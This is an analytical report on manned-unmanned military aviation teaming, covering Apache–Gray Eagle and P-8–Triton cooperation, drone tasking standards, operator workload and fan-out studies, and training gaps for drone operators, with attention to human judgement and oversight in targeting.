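Apaches were back in combat in 2026, during the war with Iran. Janes (2026) reported in March that they were operating along Iran's southern flank and attacking Iranian-aligned militias in Iraq. Army Apaches and Navy helicopters later destroyed six Iranian boats in a day, according to Task & Purpose's *US Army and Navy helicopters sink six Iranian small boats, commander says*. In June an Apache went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and a drone boat rescued its two aviators. President Trump said Iran had shot it down (PBS, 2026).

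None of this coverage mentions a Gray Eagle. A search found no published accounts of the pair working together in operations in 2025 or 2026, although the Army may not publicise such missions. The most recent event it found was the hangar test of March 2026.

### The time left for judgement

Teaming can give people more time to judge a target even if it shortens the attack. A Gray Eagle can watch a road or a house for hours before an Apache arrives. Meinders pointed out that long periods of video may reveal how people and vehicles move, and so which places to avoid to protect civilians. If the drone's crew has watched for these patterns and passed on what they learned, a fast attack at the end does little to make the decision less careful.

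The danger is greater when the crews have only just met. The Apache crew then sees only the last few minutes of activity that the drone's operator may have followed all day, or may have joined only a little earlier. The five-line message tells the crew where the target is, but they also need to know why someone thinks it is hostile and how sure that person is. Live video can put similar pressure on a commander, because once everyone can see the target, there may seem to be no reason to wait. In the Florida test, the crew following the truck could have watched it in perfect detail for several kilometres without knowing about the mortar.

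Published tests have not measured how well crews use this time. In Florida, the top score went to a team that quickly found and destroyed most or all of the enemy systems, lost no aircraft and used appropriate tactics. The scoring criteria did not mention attacks on the wrong target or give explicit credit to a crew that held its fire because it was unsure.

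## Searching the sea with a P-8 and a Triton

A patrol crew at sea may detect thousands of ships, of which only a few matter. The U.S. Navy divides the work of finding those few between two aircraft. Triton flies at about 50,000 feet and finds and tracks ships over a wide area. The P-8 investigates the ones that look important, hunts submarines and carries the weapons. *Triton Joins Poseidon in Forging a 21st Century Maritime Combat Capability* (Timperlake and Laird, 2016) gives the P-8's normal altitude as 15,000 to 30,000 feet.

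The main purpose of this division is to save the P-8's flying hours. Perkins (2017), in *Enabling Maritime ISR through the ‘Family of Systems’*, listed the steps in dealing with an enemy ship as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A patrol aircraft without weapons can only find, fix, track and assess. Perkins, a Navy captain who had flown patrol aircraft, argued that if Triton did the detecting and tracking, crewed aircraft could keep their hours for the attack.

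Triton has a 360-degree radar, a daylight and infrared camera, and equipment that detects other radars. It also receives automatic identification system (AIS) signals, which ships broadcast to report their identity and position. These sensors are good for following ships, but they cannot follow a submarine deep under water, so the Navy needs the P-8's acoustic equipment for that. Triton helps the submarine hunt mostly by watching the surface so that the P-8's crew does not have to.

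A Triton programme manager quoted by Perkins said that Triton would find a ship of interest and stay with it, and a P-8 would be called in to examine it with different sensors. Triton can also descend for a closer look, which its relative the Global Hawk was not built to do.

### Flying Triton from the ground

Two groups of pilots share each Triton flight. According to the U.S. Navy, pilots at the forward base launch and land the aircraft from a local control station with a direct radio link, and a crew at Jacksonville, Florida, flies the mission. The Navy calls a site with four Tritons an "orbit" because four aircraft are enough to keep one on station around the clock. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *MQ-4C Triton Unmanned Navy Aircraft System Stands Up a Third Orbit* (2024) reported that the Jacksonville squadron, VUP-19, was running three orbits in three regions at once by October 2024.

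Other drone units have often put pilots and payload operators in separate places, but the Navy wanted Triton's crew in one room, working as if aboard an aircraft. Timperlake and Laird describe three pilot positions in that room, so the crew can handle one Triton on its way out, one on station and one on its way home.

The work was still hard under this arrangement. Madanat (2022), a tactical coordinator in VUP-19, had led a crew of 24 on the EP-3E, a crewed aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals. He was used to following five radios and more than 20 chat rooms. On his first Triton flight, he spent his time opening spreadsheets, updating trackers and annotating slides on three computers in different corners of a 30-foot room. He wrote that there were very few points when he would have noticed a critical error in the mission computers.

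The aircraft gave him no physical reminders either, because a crew on the ground feels no turbulence or turns. A busy coordinator can forget that an aircraft thousands of miles away is flying at 300 knots. The squadron later handed some of the reporting to outside intelligence organisations, simplified its slides and had pilots help with the chat rooms. "The process isn't perfect, but it is better," Madanat wrote. This is one person's account, but it is a useful warning about automation, because software was doing much of the flying and paperwork took up the attention that this should have freed.

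### One patrol community

The Navy placed Triton in the same community as the P-8. Officers at Jacksonville told Timperlake and Laird that, having looked at the Air Force's experience with the Predator, they did not want to create a separate group of people who only flew drones. P-8 crews would deploy with the fleet and could then volunteer to fly Tritons during a tour on shore. VUP-19 shares its base with six P-8 squadrons.

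This was meant to give Triton's operators a better idea of what a P-8 crew could do with a contact and what the crew needed to know first. People who had flown both would also learn the same stretch of sea from two altitudes. The officers also thought younger sailors would rather spend their careers moving between aircraft than stay with one.

In practice the operators have come from the older P-3 and the EP-3 as well as the P-8, according to SLDinfo's *VUP-19 and the Coming of Triton to the Fleet* (2020). The U.S. Navy says a second squadron, VUP-11, absorbed many people from an EP-3 squadron disbanded in March 2025. Those people know how to gather intelligence from the air, but many may never have hunted a submarine in a P-8.

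The published arguments for this policy are based on what its designers expected. None of these accounts compares operators who had flown the P-8 with operators who had not. Madanat's first flight suggests that experience in a crewed aircraft helps more with the mission than with control-room work, which even an experienced officer had to relearn.

### How a contact reaches the P-8

When Triton's radar detects a ship, the system can compare the radar track with AIS signals to see whether the ship is broadcasting an identity, and a payload operator can turn the camera on it. The track then goes to bases on shore or to nearby aircraft. The P-8 and Triton both have Link 16, the network that carried suspected target locations to Apache crews in the Florida test.

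A Triton can also send video directly to a P-8, and first did so in flight on 2 June 2016, according to NAVAIR's *MQ-4C Triton UAS demonstrates new capabilities during flight test* (2016). The Triton tracked a target with its camera and sent the video to a distant P-8 over a radio connection called the Common Data Link. The officer leading the Triton team said this could help a P-8 crew learn about a ship and the vessels around it well before arriving. The test showed that the P-8 could receive the video, which is level 2 interoperability, but not that its crew could direct the drone.

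A crew also needs to know whether a radar track, a radio signal and a camera image belong to the same ship. The Navy uses software called Minotaur for this. It combines data from several sensors into one picture, and Triton's operators also use it to control the sensors.

Triton had Minotaur before the P-8 did. Captain Josh Guerre, the Triton programme manager, said in Defense One's *The Navy's dynamic sub-hunting duo* that once upgraded P-8s had it too, a Triton operator would receive the feeds from both aircraft, and support staff would see the same picture. In December 2025 an upgraded P-8 connected in flight to Labyrinth, Minotaur's cloud platform, and provided thousands of tracks. NAVAIR's *Enhancing the Maritime Patrol Operational Picture* (2025) says the connection lets the P-8 exchange tracks with other aircraft that use Minotaur and with staff following events from the watch floor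 on shore.

A shared picture saves people from reconciling several displays, but it can spread a mistake. If the software attaches one ship's radio signal to another ship's radar track, everybody who relies on the picture may misidentify the ship in the same way. The P-8's crew can check separately with the aircraft's own camera, as an Apache's crew can with its sight over land.

The Navy has had trouble getting Triton's data to the people who need it. The Air Force's Global Hawk has its own channel for data, but Triton depends on the Navy's existing systems. In 2020 the squadron was still working out how to get the right data to the right place. In 2025 DOT&E reported that the Navy had not fully implemented its plan for assigning Triton's missions and for processing and distributing what the aircraft collected. DOT&E also reported that the Navy had not shown a reliable way to collect signals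 intelligence with Triton.

In 2022 DOT&E also said that testers had to copy data out of Minotaur by hand, from operators' screens or from a replay of the mission. A year later the Navy still had no method for extracting every type of data. This makes it harder to establish what an operator saw and when, which an investigator would need to know if a crew had followed the wrong ship.

Triton has deployed despite these gaps. Aviation Today (2025) quoted a finding that the Navy had not shown whether the aircraft's signals intelligence worked as required in operational conditions. In February 2025, Triton still lacked approval to start its main operational test. Commanders may well find the aircraft useful, but their praise is weaker evidence of how well it works than a test that measures what it misses.

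### Two ways to redirect a Triton

Today, when a P-8 crew wants a Triton to look somewhere else, the request goes through a ground centre that may be thousands of miles away. If the people there agree, the drone's crew reroutes it and points its sensors at the new area. The results then have to get back to the P-8.

The alternative is machine-to-machine tasking, in which the P-8 sends a standard digital message that Triton's software can act on by itself. The P-8's operator would ask for a result and let the drone decide how to fly and use its sensors. This differs from the five levels of interoperability, which describe control of a sensor or a flight path.

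This depends on two standards. The Air Force Research Laboratory defines the first, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), as a set of messages for directing aircraft at the mission level. An order in this format can specify a task without specifying each turn. The US government owns the standard, and version 2.5 is dated 22 January 2026 (U.S. Air Force, 2026). The second, Open Mission Systems, covers the equipment inside an aircraft. It is meant to make it cheaper to add or replace parts from different companies, according to the laboratory's *Open Mission Systems/Universal Command and Control Interface*.

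On 5 August 2026, Boeing and Northrop Grumman announced that they had used these standards to connect a P-8 operator with a Triton in a laboratory simulation. The table outlines the exchange as Boeing (2026) and Seapower's *Tech Demo Proves Out MQ-4C Triton and P-8 Poseidon Enhanced Interoperability* describe it.

| Step | What happened in the simulation | What the companies did not report |
|---|---|---|
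| Order | The P-8 operator sent a task in UCI format and directed Triton to a specific area | Whether anyone on the ground had to approve it |
| Route | The simulated Triton planned its own route and flew it | How it would avoid other aircraft or closed airspace |
| Search | It used its sensors as the order required | How many ships there were, or how similar they looked |
| Processing | AI algorithms processed the data on board | How often they missed or misidentified a ship |
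| Report | Triton sent its findings to the P-8 | How long the whole exchange took |

The simulation showed that the two companies' software could exchange an order and a result, but not that a crew would get the right answer sooner. Boeing said the interface would reduce operators' workload and speed up commanders' decisions, but it published no measurement of either. The companies paid for the work themselves, and Boeing told TWZ that the timing of any next step would depend on what customers required.

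Direct tasking would be most attractive when a crew has poor contact with the shore. The officers at Jacksonville had argued ten years earlier that commanders could delegate decisions to a P-8's crew in such cases. But the simulated messages travelled partly by satellite relay. If an enemy jammed the satellites, a P-8 might lose contact with both a distant Triton and the ground centre.

Perkins expected the staff who manage intelligence for a whole joint force to direct Triton about as often as the naval commander would. Timperlake and Laird heard of a "tug of war" between intelligence staff, who want to collect information first, and fleet commanders, who need it at once. A P-8 crew that redirects Triton may be taking it away from a task the crew knows nothing about. Before P-8 crews can task Triton directly, the Navy needs a rule for whose orders take priority and a way for the ground crew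 to refuse an order.

If this works, the P-8 may be able to team with aircraft other than Triton, because UCI is meant to work with any American or allied aircraft that uses it. TWZ pointed to the SeaGuardian, a smaller drone that its maker has tested with dispensers for sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines. A P-8 crew could then give a drone part of the underwater search as well.

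### Why delay matters

If a P-8 crew loses sight of a ship in open water and does not know which way it went, the ship could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its top speed, for example 15 knots, multiplied by the time since the last sighting.

| Time since last sighting | Radius of the circle | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7.5 nautical miles | About 177 square nautical miles |
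| 1 hour | 15 nautical miles | About 707 square nautical miles |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 22.5 nautical miles | About 1,590 square nautical miles |
| 2 hours | 30 nautical miles | About 2,827 square nautical miles |

The area grows with the square of the delay, so four times the delay means 16 times the area. Triton's radar may still cover it easily. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026), the aircraft can cover more than 2.7 million square miles in a mission of up to 24 hours. At that average rate, it would sweep the largest circle in about two minutes.

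Picking out the right ship would take much longer. If there were one ship for every 100 square nautical miles, the smallest circle would contain about two and the largest about 28. A person or software would have to tell them apart, and a crew trying to hide might have turned off their ship's AIS.

Sending the order faster also would not shorten Triton's flight. At 300 knots, a Triton 300 nautical miles away would need an hour to get there. If the order reached it at once, the circle would cover 707 square nautical miles when it arrived. If the request first spent half an hour at a ground centre, the circle would cover 1,590. The same delay would enlarge the circle by a greater proportion if Triton were nearby, and would hardly matter if Triton had been tracking the ship all along. The Navy has not published how long a request takes today, so outsiders cannot say how much time direct tasking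 would save.

### What the crew no longer sees

Guerre told reporters in June 2025 that it was very labour-intensive for an operator to identify thousands of contacts by clicking on each one. He hoped for software that would take a description, such as a ship's length and breadth, and return "the 10 out of the 1,000" that matched. Processing the data aboard the drone would also make the link faster, because less data would have to be sent.

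The P-8's crew would still choose what to look for, where to look, and whether to fly over and check. Someone would have to judge whether a match was the ship they wanted, and a commander would decide whether to attack. But they would base those decisions on ten contacts and might never see the other 990.

Suppose a crew asks for ships longer than 150 metres, and the software measures a 155-metre ship as 145. The list omits the ship, and nothing on the P-8's display shows that it is missing. A false match is easier to catch because the crew can look at it and reject it, although people may trust a machine's classification too readily.

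Deception makes this harder. Sharp and Kaufman (2026), in *NATO’s plan to buy Triton drones*, described how the "shadow fleet" that smuggles for Russia broadcasts false positions, switches off AIS and transfers cargo between ships at sea. They thought Triton was well suited to finding such ships because it could check one kind of evidence against another. A filter that relied mainly on AIS would lose that advantage.

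An operator working through thousands of contacts by hand will also miss some, so a filter could reduce the total number of mistakes. Testers would have to examine the contacts it rejected as well as those it passed on to find out whether it does. A crew could make a similar check during a mission by widening the description and calling up the contacts the drone had left out, if the system allowed it. Triton would have to keep the original data, and neither company said whether the simulated Triton did.

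### Who flies them now

The United States and Australia are the only countries that operate Triton, and both also fly the P-8. The US Navy's second Triton squadron, VUP-11, began flying from Whidbey Island in Washington State in June 2026 and expects to reach full flight operations there by 2027. P-8 squadrons deploy in turn. On 1 April 2026, VP-26 from Jacksonville took over at Kadena in Japan from a squadron that had been there for six months (Bennett, 2026, *VP-26 Arrives in U.S. 7th Fleet for Routine Operations*).

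The Navy has few Tritons. It first planned to buy 68 and later cut the number to 27. Breaking Defense reported in April 2026 that the Navy had received 20 by 2025 and had requested no more in the 2027 budget. In 2025, Guerre gave a higher figure of 25 operational aircraft and one for testing. A Triton crashed on 9 April 2026 after it disappeared from flight-tracking websites over the Persian Gulf.

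Australia has ordered four Tritons. It had received three by November 2025, and the last is due in early 2028. The squadron's commander said his unit still had "a great deal of learning to do" before it took the aircraft on operations (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). Ground staff launch and recover the Tritons at Tindal in the north, and crews fly them remotely from Edinburgh in South Australia. Tindal is far enough inland to avoid some of the coastal weather, and at Edinburgh the crews can work with the rest of the country's surveillance staff (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

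In July 2026, Denmark, Finland, Germany and Norway announced a plan to buy up to five Tritons for NATO's own surveillance force. NATO (2026) called this a procurement, but Seapower's *NATO Signals Intent to Expand Maritime ISR Capability* (2026) reports that the four countries had signed a letter of intent. Northrop Grumman would build the aircraft, while Airbus and other European companies would provide the ground equipment and manage the data, according to Naval News' *Four NATO Allies to Procure Up to Five MQ-4C Triton HALE UAVs* (2026). Denmark, Germany and Norway fly the P-8 or are acquiring it, so they could eventually pair the two aircraft as the U.S. Navy does.

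They will need enough people to do it. Sharp and Kaufman found that NATO's existing force of five large surveillance drones in Sicily had recently been working with about 60 percent of its 600 authorised staff, and some of those people were always in training. The force averaged one flight a week, while a full staff could have managed four to six.

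## How many aircraft one crew can supervise

The number of drones a crew can supervise depends on the crew's attention as well as the equipment. An Apache's copilot-gunner who watches a drone's video still has to work the helicopter's own sight, answer the radio and help the pilot. Researchers measure the mental effort these tasks demand, called workload, to find out how much more a person could take on.

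### Measuring workload

The US Army usually measures workload by asking the pilots. *A Method to Assess the Human Factors Characteristics of Army Aviation Helicopter Crewstations* (Hicks and Durbin, 2013) describes the Bedford scale, on which pilots rate each task from 1 to 10 immediately after a mission, based on how much spare capacity they had for other tasks.

| Rating | The pilot's judgement | What it means |
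|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The workload was satisfactory | At 3, the pilot still had enough capacity for any other task they wanted to do |
| 4 to 6 | The workload was tolerable but reduced spare capacity | At 5, the pilot could not give other tasks as much attention as they wanted |
| 7 to 9 | The task was possible, but the workload was not tolerable | At 9, the pilot had no spare capacity and seriously doubted they could keep going |
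| 10 | The task was not possible | The pilot abandoned it |

Pilots can rate only what they notice about their own performance, so researchers also measure workload indirectly. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, suggest giving people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, while they control a robot. If they do more sums with a new display, the robot is taking up less of their attention. Eye trackers record which displays people look at, but people can look at a display without taking in what it shows.

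### The Apache simulator study

When the Army planned the version of the Apache that became the AH-64E, it wanted the crew's workload to rate at most 6.0 on the Bedford scale (the threshold) and preferably no more than 5.0 (the objective). In July and August 2007, the Army Research Laboratory tested whether crews could stay within these limits while using a drone.

In *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment*, Durbin and Hicks (2009) trained ten AH-64D pilots for two days and had them fly ten escort missions over simulated Afghan terrain. The copilot gunner could watch the drone's video, control its camera or direct its flight path. A separate operator could fly the drone from a workstation and talked to the crew over an intercom. Two Army pilots, each with over 3,000 flying hours, observed the missions and gave their own ratings.

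| Average Bedford rating | Copilot gunner | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Crews, with the drone | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Crews' estimate for a similar mission without it | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Expert observers, with the drone | 4.9 | 4.3 |

All the averages were within both limits, but the experts' average for the gunners was barely within the objective. Their ratings also varied enough that some missions must have scored above 5.0.

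The gap between the crews' and the experts' ratings matters to anyone considering a second drone. The crews' rating of 2.6 means a gunner has capacity for whatever else comes up, while the experts' 4.9 means the gunner is close to the point where other tasks get less attention than they need. Durbin and Hicks noted that experts usually give higher ratings than crews, probably because experts can see the whole battlefield and notice mistakes that the crew misses.

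The gunners' behaviour is some evidence for the experts' view. Occasionally a gunner neglected radio calls, let the helicopter's own sight drift to its limit, or asked for control of the drone's flight path and was then too busy to take it. Several times, crews flew close to or over their targets and fired missiles outside the permitted limits. Durbin and Hicks attributed this mainly to the short training and to symbols that did not clearly show where the aircraft were relative to the target. The experts still rated all ten missions successful, because they defined success as meeting most of the objectives without being shot down or crashing.

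### More work, but easier targets

The crews said that managing an extra sensor increased their overall workload, yet the gunners rated their workload lower with the drone than without it. They said the drone made the hardest part of the job easier. Its view from above showed them targets sooner, and because the helicopter could stay farther away, they had more time to deal with each one.

The workload ratings for individual tasks fit this explanation. With the drone, gunners' ratings fell from 4 to 2 for finding a target and from 4 to 3 for engaging one, while the rating for sending tactical reports rose from 2 to 3. Pilots' ratings for evasive manoeuvres rose from 4 to 5, and one crew member said these were too demanding to combine with using the drone. Average workload over the mission can therefore look comfortable even if the drone is a burden at the most dangerous moment.

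The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table, because the figures for missions without a drone are the pilots' estimates. Crews flew only one such mission in the study. The difference for the gunners was statistically significant, but this shows only that they consistently believed the drone had made their work easier.

Eye tracking showed that the drone drew gunners away from the helicopter's own sight, which could have given them an independent view of a target. Gunners spent 49 percent of their time looking at the drone's video, 14 percent at the display for the helicopter's sight and 6 percent out of the window. In the one mission without a drone, the gunner looked at the helicopter's sight 78 percent of the time and out of the window only 2 percent, so the drone did not stop gunners from looking outside.

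Researchers estimated from cockpit camera footage that the pilot in the rear seat spent about three-quarters of the time looking outside. This lets the gunner concentrate on a drone, but if the drone needed both crew members' attention, nobody would be watching where the helicopter was going.

The study suggests that a crew can work with one drone when someone else is available to fly it, but it did not test a crew with several drones or with nobody on the ground to help. Its ten pilots flew in a daytime simulator and knew that a crash could not kill them, so the results are not enough to establish a safe limit for combat. They could also talk easily to the drone's operator, while an Apache crew in the field may have neither a reliable connection nor a chance to plan with the operator.

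The laboratory also studied VUIT-2, the older video-only equipment, and found average workload ratings of 3.3 for gunners and 2.6 for pilots, according to figures Hicks and Durbin published later. These gunners, who could only watch, reported more work than the gunners in the other study, who could also take control. One possible reason is that a gunner who cannot move the camera has to describe what they want to see. However, these were separate studies, and the published comparison does not show whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

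### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of uncrewed vehicles one person can supervise effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a formula for it based on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. They called interaction time "interaction effort" because thinking about a robot can take longer than pressing its controls.

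**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. The formula gives 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones. After helping the first drone, the operator has 60 seconds before it needs help again, which is just enough to spend 15 seconds on each of four others.

In this example, one operator can supervise five drones only if they need attention one at a time and the operator never pauses. Each drone takes 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20 percent of the operator's time, so five drones take all of it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Four drones would exceed that level, keeping the operator busy 80 percent of the time.

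Cummings and Mitchell changed the formula to include the time a drone spends waiting for attention:

**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds before the operator starts to help it, the result is 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3 drones. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help.

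Waiting also reduces the benefit of faster controls. Halving the interaction time to 7.5 seconds would raise the number of aircraft from five to nine in the first formula, but only from three to about 3.7 in the second if the waiting time stayed the same.

### Why real capacity is lower and uneven

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Most were officers or officer cadets, and none had operated drones in service. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13.

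Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. Some operators forgot to order an attack and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a threat area. When Cummings and Mitchell included the delays from the busier sessions, the number of drones they predicted one operator could supervise fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display.

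These percentages are uncertain because only three people used each display. Every session had four drones, so the experiment did not measure how much longer delays would be with six or eight. The researchers described the formula's result as an upper limit, which is safer than treating it as the number of drones to assign to one person.

Olsen and Goodrich gave other reasons why real capacity would be lower. If there are only two targets, more than two robots may add nothing, and robots sent to the same place can get in each other's way. The operator also has to remember what each robot was doing. As the number of robots grows, it takes longer to work out what a particular one needs, so the interaction time rises.

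Neglect time can change too. A robot in difficult terrain needs help more often, and an operator who does not trust it will intervene sooner. A designer could also lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower. This would increase its fan-out but delay the job, so a buyer should ask how well the team performed as well as how many vehicles one person supervised.

The number of drones a crew can supervise may change from minute to minute in a real mission. A drone flying between waypoints may need little attention, but once it starts following a vehicle through a town, its payload operator has to watch almost constantly. Someone who can supervise four drones in transit may be able to handle only one that is following a vehicle. Differences in the tasks and in how much the drones could do alone may help explain why the limits found in earlier simulations cited by Cummings and Mitchell ranged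 from one drone to 12.

### A fighter pilot with three drones

Fan-out assumes that supervising the vehicles is the operator's only job, but a pilot also has an aircraft to fly. Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology studied this case with software that scores how much seeing, hearing, thinking and physical control each task demands. The software adds up the scores for all the tasks a pilot is doing at once, and the researchers treated a total of 60 as the point of overload.

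In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) based their workload model on nine former military pilots who had flown a simulated fighter. Each pilot commanded three drones against four enemy aircraft in missions of up to ten minutes. In the model, average workload was 33.83 without the drones and 42.34 with them, an increase of about 25 percent.

Average workload was well below 60, but in the run that Andrews and colleagues described in detail, workload exceeded 60 twice, both times when a radio call came in. The call during the attack came while the pilot was already flying, looking around and checking on a target. Without drones, workload peaked at 47, which left room for another call.

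This is a concern for real missions, which may have much more radio traffic. The model also left out emergencies, hard manoeuvres and some of pilots' routine checks, so it probably underestimated their workload. The researchers judged that the pilot could manage the three drones if someone else could take over some of the communication. In a single-seat fighter, that person would have to be outside the aircraft.

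A related thesis, *Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), compared three ways of ordering the drones to attack. The pilot needed 40 seconds with simple steering orders such as "turn left", 10 seconds with orders that left more of the work to the drone, and 5 seconds when telling it to attack a named target.

| Type of order | Time to give it | Average workload | Average enemy aircraft surviving, out of four |
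|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 40 seconds | 43.22 | 2.47 |
| Intermediate | 10 seconds | 42.73 | 1.78 |
| Attack a named target | 5 seconds | 42.15 | 1.42 |

In the model, cutting 40 seconds to five reduced workload by only about 2.5 percent, because the pilot still had to fly, fight and supervise the drones. The basic fan-out formula would predict a large gain in capacity from the same cut. The main benefit in the model was that the team destroyed more enemy aircraft, and even that depended on the drones choosing their tactics nearly as well as a pilot would.

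Andrews recommended mixing all three types of order, partly because average workload was only 19.77 in the version of the model that mixed them. But the pilot also stayed out of the fighting in that version, which probably accounts for much of the drop in workload.

### Aids that help, and what they cost

Software can reduce an operator's workload by presenting information better, giving advice or taking over some of the actions. Cummings and Mitchell tested all three. One group used a table of times and targets, and a second saw the same information as a coloured timeline. A third group's timeline also highlighted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds, so the operator was on the loop for each shot.

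The recommendations backfired in the busier sessions. Operators focused so much on improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, which waited in queues as long as they had with the plain table. The computer's advice was also sometimes poor, because solving one conflict could create another later.

The group with automatic firing did best, but its predicted capacity still fell by 36 percent once the researchers included waiting time. Although the computer could fire on schedule, the operator still had to notice when the plan was wrong. The researchers measured delays but did not establish whether operators used those 30 seconds to judge each attack well.

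Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, so a more promising aid would alert operators only to what they had missed. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested one with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student commanded three simulated drone operators protecting a convoy. An eye tracker followed the student's gaze, and the display showed a message or a flashing box if the student did not look at an important change within three seconds.

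Students scored higher with the cues than without them. Based on the published statistics, the cues accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in scores left after allowing for the other factors, which is a large effect. But only students who did the unaided trial first scored higher with the cues. Practice and the cues would both have raised their second score, while practice may have raised the other students' unaided score enough to hide the benefit of the cues.

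The cues did not significantly speed up decisions after an interruption. In interviews, 88 percent of the students said they had not noticed the cues, which suggests that the cues were not annoying but also makes it harder to tell how they helped. Jei and colleagues pointed out that the cues could not work if someone was looking away from the main display, and they have started to test sounds as well.

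Touch can also alert someone whose eyes are busy. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University in England took part in a test of this in the summer of 2025. They monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared screens alone, a vibrating vest alone and the two together. The vest vibrated in different places to show where each vehicle was coming from.

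Participants rated their awareness of the situation higher with the vest, with or without screens, than with screens alone. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations in both cases, which researchers usually consider large. However, such self-ratings partly reflect confidence. The Apache crews in the 2007 study also thought they had a good picture of the battlefield, even though some flew over their targets.

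Monitoring the drone was more demanding than monitoring the car, partly because other drones could approach from above and below. Average workload on a standard questionnaire was between 5.4 and 5.8 for the drone and between 4.6 and 4.8 for the car. Fan-out was first worked out for ground robots, so values measured with them may be too high for aircraft.

Wang and colleagues found no significant increase in workload from the vest. But they calculated that the experiment had less than a 40 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed, so the vest may increase workload slightly, and 18 participants may have been too few to show it. Each participant also monitored only one vehicle at a time. Someone supervising four drones would need to know both where the danger was and which drone a vibration referred to.

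## Training and testing a mixed team

The crews in the 2007 Apache simulator study had two days of training. Durbin and Hicks thought this short training was part of the reason some crews flew over their targets. A team that fights together has to learn more than the displays, because its members come from different jobs.

The Army had trained its drone operators mainly to gather intelligence. They flew to a set area, circled and reported what the camera showed. An operator who works with an attack helicopter has to scout, which means looking for the enemy and figuring out what they are doing. The operator must then describe the target in terms a pilot expects, mark it with a laser and know where the missile will fly.

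Pilots have to learn what the drone can see and what its operators know. Stewart, Sticha and Howse (2012), in *What are the Most Critical Skills for Manned-Unmanned Teaming?*, found that many helicopter pilots did not know how much training drone operators had received. A pilot could therefore unknowingly take radio advice from an operator who had never learned to scout.

Staff officers have to learn to plan for both crews. In Aviation Digest (2014), Captain Jeff Meinders wrote that trainers at two Army centres had to keep asking units whether they had told the drone's crew when to come to briefings. The crews ended up planning in a hurry even when there had been plenty of time.

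### The skills drone operators lacked

The most detailed published list of the skills operators need comes from the Army Research Institute, which studies soldiers' training and performance. In *Identifying Critical Manned-Unmanned Teaming Skills for Unmanned Aircraft System Operators* (2012), Sticha, Howse and colleagues drew up a list of 25 skills from Army manuals and had eight specialists correct it. Then 18 experienced drone operators and five helicopter pilots rated each skill.

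The raters imagined ten operators fresh from their initial course and sorted them into five levels, from those who would "virtually never" perform the skill effectively (1) to those who would do so all of the time (5). They also rated from 1 to 5 how much the skill mattered to attack missions, to reconnaissance missions, and to the safety of people and equipment. The researchers combined the averages into a score for how badly operators needed more training:

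**Training criticality = (5 − performance) × (importance to attack + importance to reconnaissance + importance to safety)**

The score can range from 0, when every new operator already has the skill, to 60. Keeping aircraft out of the path of shells and missiles scored highest, at 38.9. New operators averaged 1.39 on this skill, and its three importance ratings added up to 10.78, so the score was (5 − 1.39) × 10.78. The table lists some of the 25 skills.

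| Rank | Skill | New operators' performance (1 to 5) | Combined importance (3 to 15) | Training criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep aircraft clear of shells and missiles | 1.39 | 10.78 | 38.9 |
| 2 | Use the standard commands to start an attack | 1.74 | 10.65 | 34.7 |
| 3 | Pass on the plan of attack | 1.65 | 10.26 | 34.4 |
| 4 | Switch which aircraft marks the target and which fires | 2.00 | 11.26 | 33.8 |
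| 6 | Choose the best weapon | 1.39 | 9.21 | 33.3 |
| 10 | Find the enemy and keep contact | 2.91 | 13.65 | 28.5 |
| 16 | Confirm the target before an attack | 3.48 | 12.99 | 19.8 |
| 22 | Find and track targets | 3.96 | 13.35 | 13.9 |
| 25 | Describe the target | 4.26 | 12.78 | 9.5 |

The ranking reflects how poorly new operators performed each skill as well as how important it was. Choosing the best weapon came sixth, despite having the lowest combined importance of all 25 skills, because new operators were so bad at it. By importance alone, finding the enemy and keeping contact would come first. The score is useful for deciding how to spend a training budget, but the importance ratings are more useful to an evaluator watching a mission.

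Confirming the target ranked 16th, but it deserves more concern than that. The raters estimated that half of new operators would do it effectively about half the time, and that another 11 percent would do worse. An operator who fails at this step could lead a helicopter crew to attack the wrong people.

These figures are opinions about hypothetical graduates, since nobody tested real ones. The study also centred on the smaller Shadow drone, and all five pilots flew the OH-58D scout helicopter. Stewart, Sticha and Howse argued that the skills depend little on the type of aircraft because they come from scouting methods older than aviation. That seems reasonable for describing a target or keeping contact with an enemy, but less so for operating a particular data link.

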